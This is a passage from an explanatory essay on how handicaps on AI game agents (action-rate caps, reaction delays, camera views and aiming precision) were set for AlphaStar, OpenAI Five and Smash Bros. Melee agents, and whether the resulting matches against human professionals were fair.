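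Others replied that DeepMind had consulted TLO about the limits and was unlikely to have lied about doing so, since he could have contradicted it. DeepMind had also been open about other restrictions that made the result less impressive, such as the single race and the single map. The limits may well have looked fair until the agent played a professional under them. This defence explains the caps better than the chart, because DeepMind published the chart after the matches. But a company can choose a flattering chart without intending to deceive anyone, and nothing that has come out since shows whether DeepMind intended to.

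### Were spam clicks the cause?

DeepMind confirmed part of the spam-click hypothesis. Vinyals said after the broadcast that the agents' behaviour was often "very spammy" because they had learned by imitation. They repeated move orders, gave unnecessary commands to workers that were already mining and, in the version with a camera, flicked the view around early in the game. He also said that early agents trained with a very low APM "did not micro at all". This is consistent with spam using up a small allowance of actions, but one would expect the same of any agent with too few commands, because an army can still fight without close control, whereas an economy stops growing if nobody manages it.

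The most common objection was that spam would have been easy to remove. One suggestion was to clean the training data. Before the agent learned from a recorded game, a program could delete the commands that made no difference, such as a second click on the same spot or an order that the player replaced before the unit had moved. The agent would then never learn to spam. The critics argued that DeepMind would have used such a simple remedy, so spam was unlikely to have forced its decision.

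Another suggestion was to give the agent a tiny penalty for every command. According to Vinyals, AlphaStar takes about 1,000 actions in an average game. If each action lost it 0.0001 points, the penalties would total about 0.1 points per game. Reinforcement learning should then gradually eliminate redundant clicks, since they would lose points and gain nothing. A win scores two points more than a loss, so a command that raises the chance of winning by one percentage point adds 0.02 points to the expected score. That is 200 times the penalty, so the agent would still issue the command.

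The human prior that held AlphaStar close to human play helped it discover advanced strategies but also preserved bad habits, and a penalty on clicks would have had to overcome that prior. Cleaning the data avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to tell which clicks are redundant. A reader on Boing Boing's forum argued that repeated clicks are often useful because each new order makes the game recalculate the units' routes and stops part of a group from wandering off around an obstacle. If so, a filter that deleted every repeat would also delete some good play. These difficulties make it more believable that spam survived in the January agents, but they don't show that spam determined the cap.

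There is also some tension within the hypothesis. A spam click is by definition not an effective action. If AlphaStar's bursts were mostly spam, its APM exaggerated its advantage and the matches were fairer than they looked. If the bursts were useful commands, the agent could stop spamming when it mattered. Pietikäinen's argument holds only if the agent spammed enough to require a looser cap but stopped in the fights that decide games. That is possible, and it is consistent with Vinyals's examples, which mostly concern routine moments, and with Korzekwa finding no spam in the combat bursts.

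But spam in routine moments would rarely have used up the allowance for a fight. The longest window in the January caps was one minute, so a command stopped counting after 60 seconds at most. Spam could therefore have weakened an agent's control of its army only if it occurred during the fight or in the minute before. Someone could test this by using the published replays to count the redundant commands in the last minute before each battle, but no such count seems to have appeared.

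The changes DeepMind made later in 2019 provide the best evidence on whether spam ruled out a strict cap. In February, Irpan had proposed tightening the limits, perhaps adding a per-second limit, to see whether the agent would have to learn something new. DeepMind (2019) announced in October that it had worked with TLO to tighten the limits. Korzekwa had already noticed the difference in replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar on the European ladder. In the games he looked at, the suspected agent's APM peaked at 380, outside combat, though he examined these games less thoroughly than the earlier ones.

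DeepMind did this while still training its agents on human replays, so imitation did not rule out a strict cap. The agent trained only by imitation presumably kept any spam it had copied, yet it played as well under the new cap as without one.

The new cap nevertheless fits Pietikäinen's account in counting only non-duplicate actions. An agent that habitually repeats actions does not use up its allowance by doing so, which largely removes the conflict he described between spam and a strict cap. DeepMind has not said whether it exempted duplicates for this reason. It also changed how it reported speed, publishing distributions of effective actions per minute alongside the ordinary APM figures for the final AlphaStar agent and for human players.

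## Reaction time and how delay was imposed

A cap on action rate doesn't slow an agent's first response. An agent allowed one action a minute could still act a few milliseconds after an enemy came into view, before a human opponent had noticed anything. Developers who want humanlike reactions therefore need a separate limit on reaction time, the delay between a game event and the player's first response to it.

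An agent's reaction time is the sum of three delays:

1. The agent waits for its next observation, because it does not look at the game continuously.
2. It computes a response.
3. Its command waits to take effect in the game.

In his 2017 post on OpenAI's first Dota bot, Irpan noted that the game may have changed a lot by the time a command arrives, so the agent always acts on old information. He added that people deal with the same problem because they have to process the picture, decide and then move their hands.

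### OpenAI Five: from 80 to 200 milliseconds

OpenAI's 1v1 bot reacted in 67 ms, or two frames of Dota. In June 2018, OpenAI reported an average reaction time of 80 ms for OpenAI Five and acknowledged that this was faster than humans. OpenAI thought such differences mattered most in one-on-one games, though people had learned from the 1v1 bot and adapted to it.

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot took an average of 82.5 ms to react to an event, as Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, explained in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). Dota runs at 30 frames per second, so a frame lasts 33 ms. The agent observed only every fourth frame because of the same frameskip that capped its action rate. An event could therefore go unseen for zero to three frames, or 1.5 on average. The agent could respond on the next frame, which brings the average to 2.5 frames.

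In July 2018, OpenAI announced that it had raised the reaction time from 80 ms to 200 ms. Berner and colleagues later described how the delay worked in the finished agent. The game runs for another four frames while the network computes, and the agent's action takes effect only when the next observation is ready. Each action therefore responds to the previous observation rather than the current one.

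If the frames in one observation are numbered 1 to 4, the network receives them after frame 4, computes during frames 5 to 8 and acts on frame 9. The reaction time therefore ranges from five frames, for an event on frame 4, to eight frames, for an event on frame 1. The table compares these figures with Brockman's calculation for the earlier version.

| Frame on which the event happens | Delay, June 2018 | Delay, finished agent |
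|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 frames (133 ms) | 8 frames (267 ms) |
| 2 | 3 frames (100 ms) | 7 frames (233 ms) |
| 3 | 2 frames (67 ms) | 6 frames (200 ms) |
| 4 | 1 frame (33 ms) | 5 frames (167 ms) |
| Average | 2.5 frames (83 ms) | 6.5 frames (217 ms) |

The averages differ by exactly four frames, or 133 ms. OpenAI didn't say in July how it had lengthened the reaction time, but adding four frames would have raised it from 80 ms to about 213 ms, close to the 200 ms it announced. If OpenAI did this, the change that brought the agent near human speed also saved money. Berner and colleagues say they accepted slower reactions to gain efficiency, since the game and the network could then run at the same time without waiting for each other.

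Berner and colleagues found that the network never learned to use its option to delay an action by a few frames, and that acting at the start of each four-frame step worked better. The delays in the table are therefore close to the agent's actual delays.

Berner and colleagues cite a human reaction time of 250 ms, measured in controlled experiments. The finished agent was faster than that in three of the four cases, and 33 ms faster on average. Berner and colleagues add that people probably take longer than 250 ms to react during a game of Dota, so the agent's real advantage was probably larger. The agent was also more consistent than any person, because it never took longer than 267 ms to respond to something it had observed unless its policy delayed the response.

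OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that the longer reaction time changed the agent's play, but it published no measurements with the statement, such as results of matches between a fast version and a slow one. The statement is believable for a game in which each player controls one hero. It doesn't show that reflexes were unimportant, because an agent that trains under a delay can learn to allow for it, and its play may then look much the same.

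Spectators could not judge the delay reliably. After the match against OG in April 2019, Irpan wrote that the agent's reactions looked more believable than before, like those of a player with very good mechanics. He guessed that OpenAI had added a fixed delay between choosing an action and executing it, which is close to what Berner and colleagues describe. But OpenAI had announced the 200 ms figure nine months earlier, before the matches of August 2018, so the improvement he noticed may have had another cause.

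### AlphaStar's two delays

Silver later broke down the 350 ms average delay that DeepMind had reported for AlphaStar in January 2019. The agent observed the game every 250 ms on average, its network took about 50 ms to compute an action, and communication with the game took another 50 ms.

This sum counts the whole gap between two observations, as if every event happened just after the first observation. But an event is equally likely to happen at any point in the gap. If every gap lasted exactly 250 ms, the average wait would be 125 ms and the average reaction time would be 225 ms, slightly shorter than the 250 ms human figure.

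The gaps were not equal, however, because the agent chose their length. For gaps of varying length D, the average wait for an event that comes at a random moment is

average wait = E[D²] / (2 × E[D])

where E means the average. Suppose half the gaps last 50 ms and half last 450 ms. They still average 250 ms, but most events fall in the long ones, so the average wait is 205 ms. Agents with the same average gap can therefore have quite different reaction times, and an average says even less about how fast an agent reacts in a fight, when it may be looking much more often than usual.

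In the *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues replaced the earlier single figure with two delays for the final agent. The first is a latency of about 110 ms from when the game produces an observation to when it executes the resulting action, which covers communication, processing the observation and computing the response. The second is the wait the agent chooses before its next observation, which averages 370 ms and can last several seconds.

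AlphaStar can react to an event in roughly 110 to 155 ms. It responds about 110 ms after observing the game, and it chooses how long to wait before observing again. It typically waits 370 ms, which brings the total to 480 ms, much slower than a person. But it can choose to wait a single game step, or 45 ms, so that an event goes unseen for at most 45 ms. The rate cap doesn't prevent this, since it allows short bursts of one command per step.

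Reinforcement learning rewards only winning, so it encourages the agent to use this freedom by waiting briefly when a fast response wins fights and longer when little is happening. The human prior counteracts this by favouring waits like those of human players. DeepMind published the overall distribution of waits but did not separate fights from quiet periods, so readers cannot tell from the paper how quickly AlphaStar reacted during fights. Like the average action rate that DeepMind reported in January, the average wait can hide faster play during fights.

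OpenAI's method ensured that OpenAI Five could never respond to an event in less than 167 ms. DeepMind could have set a minimum reaction time for AlphaStar too, by delaying every command by a fixed time on top of the latency.

Once AlphaStar had chosen to wait two seconds, it couldn't act sooner if an enemy appeared after half a second. Vinyals and colleagues say that this is why it may react late to unexpected situations. A person looking elsewhere can still notice a flash or a sound and turn to it. AlphaStar was therefore slow mainly when an attack came as a surprise, and could be very quick when it had already detected a fight.

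AlphaStar's 110 ms latency existed only in live play against people, where its commands arrived about two and a half game steps late. The agent trained without this delay, so it never had the chance to learn to compensate, for example by aiming where a moving target would be a tenth of a second later. A delay can therefore weaken an agent more if the agent has not trained with it.

### What the human figure measures

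The figure of 250 ms comes from a very easy task. A person in a laboratory waits for a light or a shape and presses a button as soon as it appears. The person knows what will appear but not when, already has a finger on the button, and has nothing else to do.

A player in the middle of a game has to recognise which of many possible events has happened and choose one of many possible responses, and both take time. Under Hick's law, reaction time rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so each doubling of the options adds about the same amount. The player may also react more slowly because they are busy with something else or looking at another part of the screen.

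People take longer to respond when a decision is harder, but a neural network doesn't. AlphaStar's does roughly the same amount of computation for an obvious retreat as for a complicated battle. If a developer sets an agent's delay to 250 ms, the agent will match people's speed on the simplest response and be faster on every harder one, because the delay accounts for the time people take to see and press but not the extra time they take to decide.

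A reader who commented on Korzekwa's analysis of AlphaStar argued that people can click on predetermined spots fast enough to control individual StarCraft units, but are held back in a real game by having to work out where to click. In the reader's view, an AI with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control would make largely the same "inhuman" plays. The comment probably understates the difficulty of input, but a delay of fixed length cannot reproduce the limit it describes.

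People also have ways of responding sooner than 250 ms. They can practise, and players of fast games tend to have quicker reactions. They can also use sound, which people respond to somewhat faster than pictures. Most importantly, they can anticipate. A player who expects an ambush can choose a response in advance and wait for the first sign of the attack, much as in the laboratory test. A player who guesses correctly can even act before the event. A fair delay for an agent therefore depends on how far ahead the agent can predict. Researchers studied this most directly in a fighting game.

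### Delay in Super Smash Bros. Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 Nintendo game in which two characters try to knock each other off a platform. It runs at 60 frames per second and is faster than StarCraft or Dota, so reaction time matters more. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes agents that read the characters' positions and movements directly from the game's memory and trained by playing against themselves. The researchers took one agent to two major tournaments, where it came out ahead of ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th. In the listed results, it scored 65 knockouts and suffered 36.

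The agent reacted in two frames, or 33 ms, whereas people need more than 200 ms. The researchers called this the main criticism of their work. They responded that the agent played Captain Falcon, whose attacks take about 15 frames (250 ms) to become active, which makes it hard to punish an opponent instantly. But its opponents generally played the same character. An agent that reacts in 33 ms can easily avoid such slow attacks, while a person who needs 200 ms has almost no time left to dodge.

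They then tried delaying the agent's actions. To compensate, they gave the network the most recent frames and its actions on them. Agents with a delay of two or four frames still played fairly well, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten. The researchers suspected that the handicap itself was only part of the reason. A delay also separates each action further from its reward, which makes it harder to learn which actions were good.

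Two of the three researchers returned to the problem a year later in *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018), which imposed the delay with a queue. Each new action joins the back of the queue, and the game executes the one at the front. If the queue holds d actions, every action takes effect exactly d steps after the agent chose it. Unlike AlphaStar's waits, this delay is the same whatever the agent does.

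"At Human Speed" first measured how delay affects ordinary agents. On six Atari games with delays of up to 333 ms, scores fell as the delay grew on every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were mixed. In Smash Bros., agents trained for a day against the game's hardest built-in opponent, with delays of up to 250 ms. Those with longer delays learned more slowly and ended with lower scores.

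Delay makes play harder because the agent doesn't know what the situation will be when its action takes effect. In Smash Bros., a character can be in any of more than three hundred animation states, such as jumping, rolling or reeling from a blow, and an action that is right in one may be useless in the next. The agent can in principle work out what will happen from the current state and the actions already in the queue. But with the 2017 agent's 54 possible actions and a queue of seven, there are 54⁷, or about 1.3 trillion, possible queues for every game state.

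Their solution was to give the agent a second network that predicts the present. Call this network P. It takes a state of the game and an action and estimates the next state. At time t the agent has the observed state s(t) and the queue of d actions that it chose earlier but the game has not yet executed. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It applies P to s(t) and the oldest action in the queue, which gives an estimate of the state one step later.
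2. It applies P to that estimate and the next action in the queue, and continues until it has used all d actions.
3. It chooses its new action for the final estimate, which describes the moment when the game will execute that action.

When the researchers trained agents against one another with a delay of four steps (200 ms), the agent that predicted all four steps easily beat those that predicted two or none. Prediction did not help against the built-in opponent, which is so easy to exploit that the simpler and faster agents did slightly better.

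They also tested the agents against Professor Pro, then the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world rankings.

| Agent | Delay | Training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 12 frames (200 ms) | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| With prediction | 12 frames (200 ms) | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| With prediction | 14 frames (233 ms) | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

The researchers considered 12 frames the shortest plausible human reaction time and 15 frames the average. The agent with prediction did better after less than half the training, but this comparison is based on very few games. If the two agents with a 12-frame delay had been equally strong, there would still have been about a 15% chance that the one with prediction got all three wins. The matches between agents are better evidence that prediction helps.

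These agents had human reaction times but did not act at a human pace. They chose an action every two frames, or 1,800 times a minute, which Firoiu and colleagues contrast with StarCraft professionals, who rarely exceed 400. Matching both human reaction time and human action rate requires a delay and a rate cap.

### Does prediction defeat the limit?

Firoiu and colleagues argue that an agent that undoes its delay is doing what people do, rather than evading the rule. They cite the flash-lag effect, an optical illusion in which a moving object appears to be ahead of a stationary flash when the two are side by side. One explanation is that people see the brain's prediction of where the object is now, rather than where it was when the light reached the eye. They think such prediction is how people can return a tennis serve despite their slow nerves and muscles.

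Prediction also can't recover information that does not exist yet. If an opponent picks at random between a high attack and a low one, no model can reliably predict which it will be before the attack begins, and the agent still observes it 200 ms late. Prediction can offset the delay only for things that follow from information the agent already has, such as the path of a falling character or the effect of its own queued actions, and people can foresee those too.

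A machine may, however, compensate for the delay by predicting much better than a person can. A model that receives exact positions and speeds can forecast a fall to within a fraction of a character's width, and it may learn an opponent's habits from millions of games. The delay protects predictable opponents less. Firoiu and colleagues did not measure whether their model's forecasts were better than a professional's, so their results do not show how humanlike the compensation is. With a delay of 300 ms, the extra computation needed for prediction took so long that the agent could no longer keep up with the game.

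Prediction seems a legitimate way to play under a delay. Every good player does it, and a rule against it would be almost impossible to enforce. OpenAI Five had a network with memory, and much of its ten months of training probably took place under the longer delay, so it could have learned a similar correction without a separate model. That would help explain why OpenAI saw no change in its play. But because an AI can predict, a delay of 200 ms guarantees a human reaction time only to events the AI does not foresee.

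### Delays that vary

The delays described so far are either fixed or chosen by the agent. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on what happens when delays vary.

In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers, 2026), agents play the fighting game Street Fighter II and choose both an action and how long to hold it before deciding again. AlphaStar similarly chose how long to wait before acting again. The researchers found that the agents mostly chose long holds regardless of the situation, even when an opponent was close or their health was low.

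They also did no better than agents with a well-chosen fixed frameskip. Against the built-in opponent they had trained on, agents that decided every 4 frames won 74% of 100 games, and agents that decided every 16 frames won all of them. An agent that decided every 60 frames, or once per second, also won all 100, but it had learned to repeat moves that this scripted opponent couldn't handle. It won no games against seven of eleven characters it had not met in training.

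These results show that an agent that can react quickly will not necessarily do so. But they are weak evidence about AlphaStar, because its training league included agents meant to find and exploit such weaknesses. The results also suggest that wins against a scripted opponent are a poor test of whether a delay matters. Firoiu and colleagues had similarly found that prediction brought no benefit against the computer opponent in Smash Bros.

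In the other study, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), Simmons, De Ath and Everson tried to copy the variation in human delays. They wanted simulated partners to train agents that would later work with people. Their game is Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft using a main engine and side thrusters.

A person's reaction times are not spread evenly around an average. Most are close together, but a few are much longer because attention lapses, and none are much shorter. Researchers commonly describe this with an ex-Gaussian distribution, in which each reaction time is the sum of two random parts:

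T = X + Y

X follows a normal distribution and Y follows an exponential distribution. Y is usually small but occasionally large, which produces the long tail. An agent with a fixed delay never has these occasional slow reactions, so it is more reliable than any person, even if its average reaction time is the same.

Simmons and colleagues drew three separate delays from distributions of this kind. The agent perceives an event after a processing delay of typically 80 to 110 ms, and its decisions take effect after a motor delay of about 70 ms. The third delay makes the agent wait 120 to 150 ms after starting one input before it can start another, which also limits its action rate. Each agent received its own typical values. The researchers took the ranges from published studies of human physiology and did not fit them to the people who played their game.

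One study compared 45 delayed agents with 45 unconstrained agents and 20 people new to the game. Across 22 measures of behaviour, the delayed agents were clearly closer to the human players. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the delayed agents 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times. The delayed agents also had trouble detecting small changes in speed and angle, so the closer match can't be attributed to the delays alone.

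The delays did not produce human reaction times. When the spacecraft tilted, people took 286 ms to correct it. The delayed agents took 131 ms, slightly less than the 146 ms of the agents with no delay. Their time was also shorter than the 140 to 190 ms that the processing and motor delays typically add up to, so they probably began many corrections before they had perceived the tilt. Their networks had memory and received the craft's speed of rotation, so they could forecast its angle. Some corrections may also have come from inputs already under way.

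The processing and motor delays account for only about half to two-thirds of the 286 ms that people took. The remaining 100 to 150 ms presumably went into noticing the tilt and deciding how to respond. The players were beginners and would probably have been faster with practice. But the agents, which had human delays in perceiving and moving, still did not need as long as people to decide.

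## Accuracy, selection and field of view

Limits on an agent's action rate and reaction time do not affect how precisely it aims, which units it can command together or how much of the map it sees. AlphaStar had an advantage over people in all three. DeepMind later gave it a camera view, which removed most of its advantage in how much it could see but left most of its advantage in aiming and selection.

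### Commands without a mouse

To pull one wounded soldier out of a fight, a human player finds the soldier, moves the pointer onto it, clicks, moves the pointer to a safe spot and clicks again. If the fight is off screen, the player has to move the camera there first. Through the raw interface, AlphaStar sent one command containing the action (move), an identifier for the soldier and a destination. It had no pointer to move, so the command took the same time whether the destination was next to the soldier or across the map.

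People also misclick, because StarCraft units crowd together and flying units can cover the ones on the ground. AlphaStar could choose the wrong unit, but it never selected a different unit by accident.

Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, examined 90 of the agent's replays. In one game played by the ladder version, a group of Zerglings, which are small, fast melee units, ran in to kill AlphaStar's workers. Liu thinks a sensible human would have retreated. Fighting back meant picking injured workers out of a moving crowd and sending each one back to the minerals, which required moving the mouse across the screen and back every time. AlphaStar fought back and lost no workers. Liu argues that it would not have chosen such aggressive tactics without perfect control, so precision affected its strategy as well as its fighting.

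AlphaStar also had an advantage in selecting units. A human can drag a box around neighbouring units, click on them one at a time or recall a control group set up earlier. To pull back the five most damaged soldiers from a group of thirty, a player may need five aimed clicks to select them and a sixth to send them away. AlphaStar could specify any subset of its units in a single command, which counted as one action under the cap. DeepMind's conversion rate of up to three in-game actions per agent command therefore understates the work a human would have to do in such cases.

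The raw interface also made the game easier to learn. Liu compared the two kinds of control on a small task, building an economy in the opening minutes. With human-style actions (move the camera, click on a worker, place the building), the agent had about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ possible combinations to explore, two billion times more than the roughly 17 million with raw actions. The agent with raw actions learned faster, while the one with human-style actions made no progress.

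### Fitts's law

People can aim quickly or exactly, but they have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Fitts's law, named after the psychologist who measured this in the 1950s, is usually written for computer pointing as

T = a + b × log₂(D / W + 1)

where T is the time needed to reach a target, D is the distance to it and W is its width. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device.

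Plausible values for a quick mouse user are a = 0.1 seconds and b = 0.1 seconds. With these values, reaching a soldier 50 pixels wide and 800 pixels away takes 0.1 + 0.1 × log₂(17), or about 0.51 seconds. If the player allows only 0.3 seconds, they can count on hitting only an area about 267 pixels wide at that distance. This is more than five times the soldier's width, and in a crowded fight it may contain several other units.

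At half a second per aimed click, a player can make about ten in five seconds. Professionals act faster because many of their actions are key presses and their next target is often nearby (at a distance of 100 pixels, the formula gives 0.26 seconds). AlphaStar's speed did not depend on the target's distance or width. In January 2019 its cap allowed 50 commands in five seconds, and it could aim all of them with equal precision. A human and an agent with the same action rate in combat therefore do not have the same control over their armies.

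After the broadcast, some viewers suggested adding random errors to the agent's aim, with larger errors for commands that followed each other quickly. Liu proposes a simpler handicap, making an agent's control only 95% accurate, or as little as 80% during training. A fixed error rate would stop an agent from relying on perfect execution, but it would spoil slow, careful commands as often as rushed ones, so it is further from Fitts's law than the viewers' suggestion.

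### Fighting on several fronts

The agents that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 had no camera. They received the exact position and health of every unit on the map that the fog of war did not hide. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), on the player forum TL.net, likened this to zooming out as far as possible rather than using a cheat that removes the fog.

Vinyals said that DeepMind had relaxed the limits on the agent's view mostly to save computation. AlphaStar took about 1,000 actions in an average game, not counting camera moves. Human players move the camera so often that including those moves could double or triple the number of actions.

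The whole-map view mattered most when AlphaStar fought in several places at once. Viewers singled out the fourth game against MaNa, when the agent relied on Stalkers, ranged units that can learn to teleport a short distance. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers easily. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into groups, attacked from three sides in a battle about three screens wide, and kept teleporting individual Stalkers out of danger. A human could have watched only one side closely at a time and would have missed the moment when a Stalker on another side needed to escape.

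Korzekwa thinks the view was probably a significant advantage, because it made distant groups easier to control together and saved the agent the actions people use to look around. MaNa said afterwards that unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's game and that it had won whenever the armies were similar in size. He saw few crucial decisions in the games and attributed its victories to mechanics, which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's explanation that AlphaStar had made better strategic choices.

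DeepMind argued that the agents had an "implicit focus of attention". On average they "switched context" about 30 times per minute, similar to MaNa and TLO. The announcement doesn't define a context switch, and an average over whole games can hide much faster switching in decisive battles. Switching also takes more work for a person, who has to move the camera and take in the new scene, while AlphaStar already had the details of both places.

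A wide view can also weaken units that rely on going unnoticed. Cloaked units appear to a human as a faint shimmer that is easy to miss even on screen. Vinyals said that the agents at first received no information about the shimmer, but that DeepMind later added a signal for any position with a cloaked unit. An agent with that signal and a view of the whole map can't overlook a cloaked unit, although it still needs a detector to target one.

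### MaNa's win against the camera version

After the December matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to choose where to look. It could see only what was on its screen and aim only at places on that screen. According to Vinyals, it still had a list of what it had built, so it did not have to look around its base to find out.

MaNa beat this version live on 24 January 2019. He loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base. Each time, the agent brought its whole army home, then sent it out again when the transport withdrew. The agent never built a Phoenix, a flying fighter that could have chased the transport away. MaNa used the time to build an army well suited to beating Stalkers, and won.

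One forum user remarked that the result should read 10–0 for the raw interface and 0–1 for the camera interface. This is accurate, but it makes the camera look like the cause. Korzekwa lists three possible explanations:

- The agent could not cope with the extra work of controlling a camera.
- It had not trained for long enough.
- AlphaStar had always had flaws that a good player could exploit, and MaNa found one in his sixth game.

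Korzekwa favours the first two. The camera version seemed less willing to split its army and less able to handle events at opposite ends of the map, as one would expect of an agent that has to remember what it cannot see. But it had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. The agents that played TLO had also trained for about seven days, and they lost 94% of their training games against the ones that later beat MaNa. A gap that large could explain the camera version's defeat even if the camera made no difference.

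The third explanation is also hard to rule out, because MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar and had time to think about them. The agent's mistake also looks more like a poor decision than a failure to see the transport, since it reacted to the transport every time but never found a better response. Silver said it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or the choice of training opponents.

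DeepMind had trained a new agent with the raw interface alongside the camera agent for its internal tests, and could have made a better comparison by having MaNa play several games against each. The difference in results would have been much stronger evidence of the camera's effect. Both agents exceeded an internal rating of 7,000, with the camera agent only slightly behind, but those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may never have tried MaNa's trick with the transport.

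### What the final version could still do

When DeepMind announced in October 2019 that the ladder version of AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster rank, it said the agent now had "the same kind of constraints that humans play under", including a camera. The camera view was a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, and the agent moved it with a special action. The *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues acknowledges that some differences remained. The table compares the final interface, as the paper describes it, with what a human player has.

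| | Human player | AlphaStar, 2019 ladder version |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy units outside the camera view | Dots on the small overview map | Owner and exact position, but not type or health |
| Own units outside the camera view | Dots, and the contents of control groups | Full details |
| Selecting units outside the camera view | Mainly through control groups | Any set of units, directly |
| Aiming at a place outside the camera view | A click on the overview map | Any point on a 256 × 256 grid |
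| Enemy armour upgrades and time until a unit can fire again | The player must remember or work them out | Listed for enemy units in view |
| Units hidden behind others | Hard to see and click on | Listed separately |

The camera restricted some commands. For example, AlphaStar could place buildings only within the camera's view. It also no longer noticed cloaked units outside that view.

Inside the camera view, people could aim at open ground more precisely than the agent. If each grid square was one game unit wide, the view contained 32 × 20 = 640 possible targets, while an ordinary monitor has about two million pixels. The coarse grid mattered less in combat, because AlphaStar attacked a unit by selecting it directly instead of choosing a grid square.

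Vinyals and colleagues say that the agent did not seem to exploit its extra powers of aiming and selection, which they attribute to the human prior. They cite TLO, who found the agent's control "excellent and precise" but not superhuman. He added that when he attacked in several places, the agent no longer always caught everything. His testimony is useful because he is a professional who had also played the earlier version, but he was advising the team and is a co-author of the paper.

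Replays suggest that AlphaStar still selected units differently from human players. Korzekwa reports that the accounts people suspected of being AlphaStar used no control groups, which he had never known a high-level player to do. The Dutch streamer Lowko noticed this when he reviewed a game against one of them. An agent that can specify units directly doesn't need control groups, so AlphaStar never had to set them up or remember them. Their absence doesn't show that it often commanded units off screen.

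### How much the camera cost

DeepMind measured the effect of the camera on agents that had learned only by imitating humans. In the published figure, the agent with the camera interface won 87% of its games against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, and the agent without it won 96%. (The same two percentages appear elsewhere in the paper for a different experiment, in which DeepMind gave an agent extra training on replays of top players.)

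The gap is larger than it looks because both win rates are high. The camera agent failed to win 13% of its games, more than three times the rate of the agent without a camera. In the Elo system, used to rate chess players, these win rates correspond to a difference of about 220 points. If that difference held in a direct match, the agent without a camera would win nearly four games out of five.

The result of the camera test may not carry over to the final AlphaStar. DeepMind put the Elite opponent at around the level of a human in the Gold league, the third-lowest of seven, and such an opponent may not take advantage, as a professional would, when an agent looks the wrong way. Reinforcement learning might also teach an agent to use its camera better than the people it first imitated. The two agents of January 2019, both trained with reinforcement learning, were almost equally strong in internal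 games. The *Nature* paper doesn't repeat the camera test with agents trained this way, so how much the camera weakens the final AlphaStar is unknown.

### Liu's objections

Liu calls AlphaStar's view a "fake camera" because the agent could still see and command its own units outside it. His broader complaint is that DeepMind changed the problem. In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard had presented StarCraft II as a game for agents to play through a humanlike interface, selecting units by their position on the screen. AlphaStar solved an easier version, and Liu worries that people will think the original is solved too. His objection fairly describes what AlphaStar did, and the *Nature* paper discloses the raw interface, but the objection does little to establish how much easier that interface made the task.

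Liu's estimate that AlphaStar issued 58% more useful commands than its human opponents needs more caution. In AlphaStar's Protoss games on the ladder, he found that the agent averaged 182 effective actions per minute (EPM) and its opponents 154. Camera moves made up about half of the humans' actions but only a third of AlphaStar's, and he got the 58% by removing them from both averages. He thinks the shares differ because people often scroll by pushing the pointer against the edge of the screen, which registers as many small moves, while AlphaStar jumps straight to a new place.

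But StarCraft II doesn't count camera movements in APM. If it also leaves them out of EPM, Liu subtracted them from totals that never included them, and AlphaStar's lead was only 18%.

Liu wants developers to make future agents mechanically weaker than human players, so that the agents have to win through better tactics. This would avoid the difficulty of matching human dexterity exactly. A win under such limits would also be more convincing than AlphaStar's, but a loss would be harder to interpret.

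### OpenAI Five and the fastest human cameras

OpenAI never imposed a camera restriction on its Dota agent. The company acknowledged in June 2018 that OpenAI Five instantly saw positions, health and the items each hero carried, which human players have to check by hand. To judge whether an enemy can survive one more spell, a person has to estimate from a health bar and may have to click on the enemy to see its items. The agent received the exact numbers at every observation.

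Until shortly before that announcement, the data also left out the areas where a certain spell rains shrapnel on the ground, which human players can see on the screen. The agent learned to walk out of these areas because its health was falling, but it couldn't avoid walking into them.

A wide view probably helps less with moving a single hero than with moving an army, since most of what a hero can affect is close by. It may help more with teamwork. Five human players look at different parts of the map and have to tell one another what they see, while each of OpenAI's five networks received everything visible to the team. OpenAI credited its agent's success largely to coordination, some of which may have come from this shared view.

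Some people come close to watching everything. The Japanese esports journalist 飯田 (2026), in *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* ("Video of Faker's '20 camera switches in 7 seconds' draws attention"), describes a video of Faker, a star player of the Dota-like game League of Legends. The game's official esports account posted it on 7 November 2026, during the world championship. It shows Faker crossing the map in a match against Karmine Corp. He uses five keys to jump the camera to different places and a sixth to open the scoreboard.

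According to the headline, Faker switched his camera 20 times in seven seconds. The article's figure of more than 20 is for checks of lanes and items, which include looks at the scoreboard, so he may have switched the camera fewer times. He still changed what was on his screen about three times a second.

飯田 adds that Faker doesn't take in everything on each screen. He is thought to look for differences from what he saw there before, and some of the key presses may only keep his fingers warm. He also did this during a quiet walk across the map, with one character to control. The December 2018 version of AlphaStar had complete and exact information about every visible unit without having to press a key, while it was fighting on three sides.

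## How much of the agents' strength came from speed

To find out whether an agent won because it was faster, researchers can change its speed, keep everything else the same and measure how its strength changes. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar and with a set of agents for the shooting game Quake III Arena. The agents stayed strong when slowed down, at least within limits. But DeepMind published no such experiment on the agents that beat TLO and MaNa.

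### AlphaStar under seven caps

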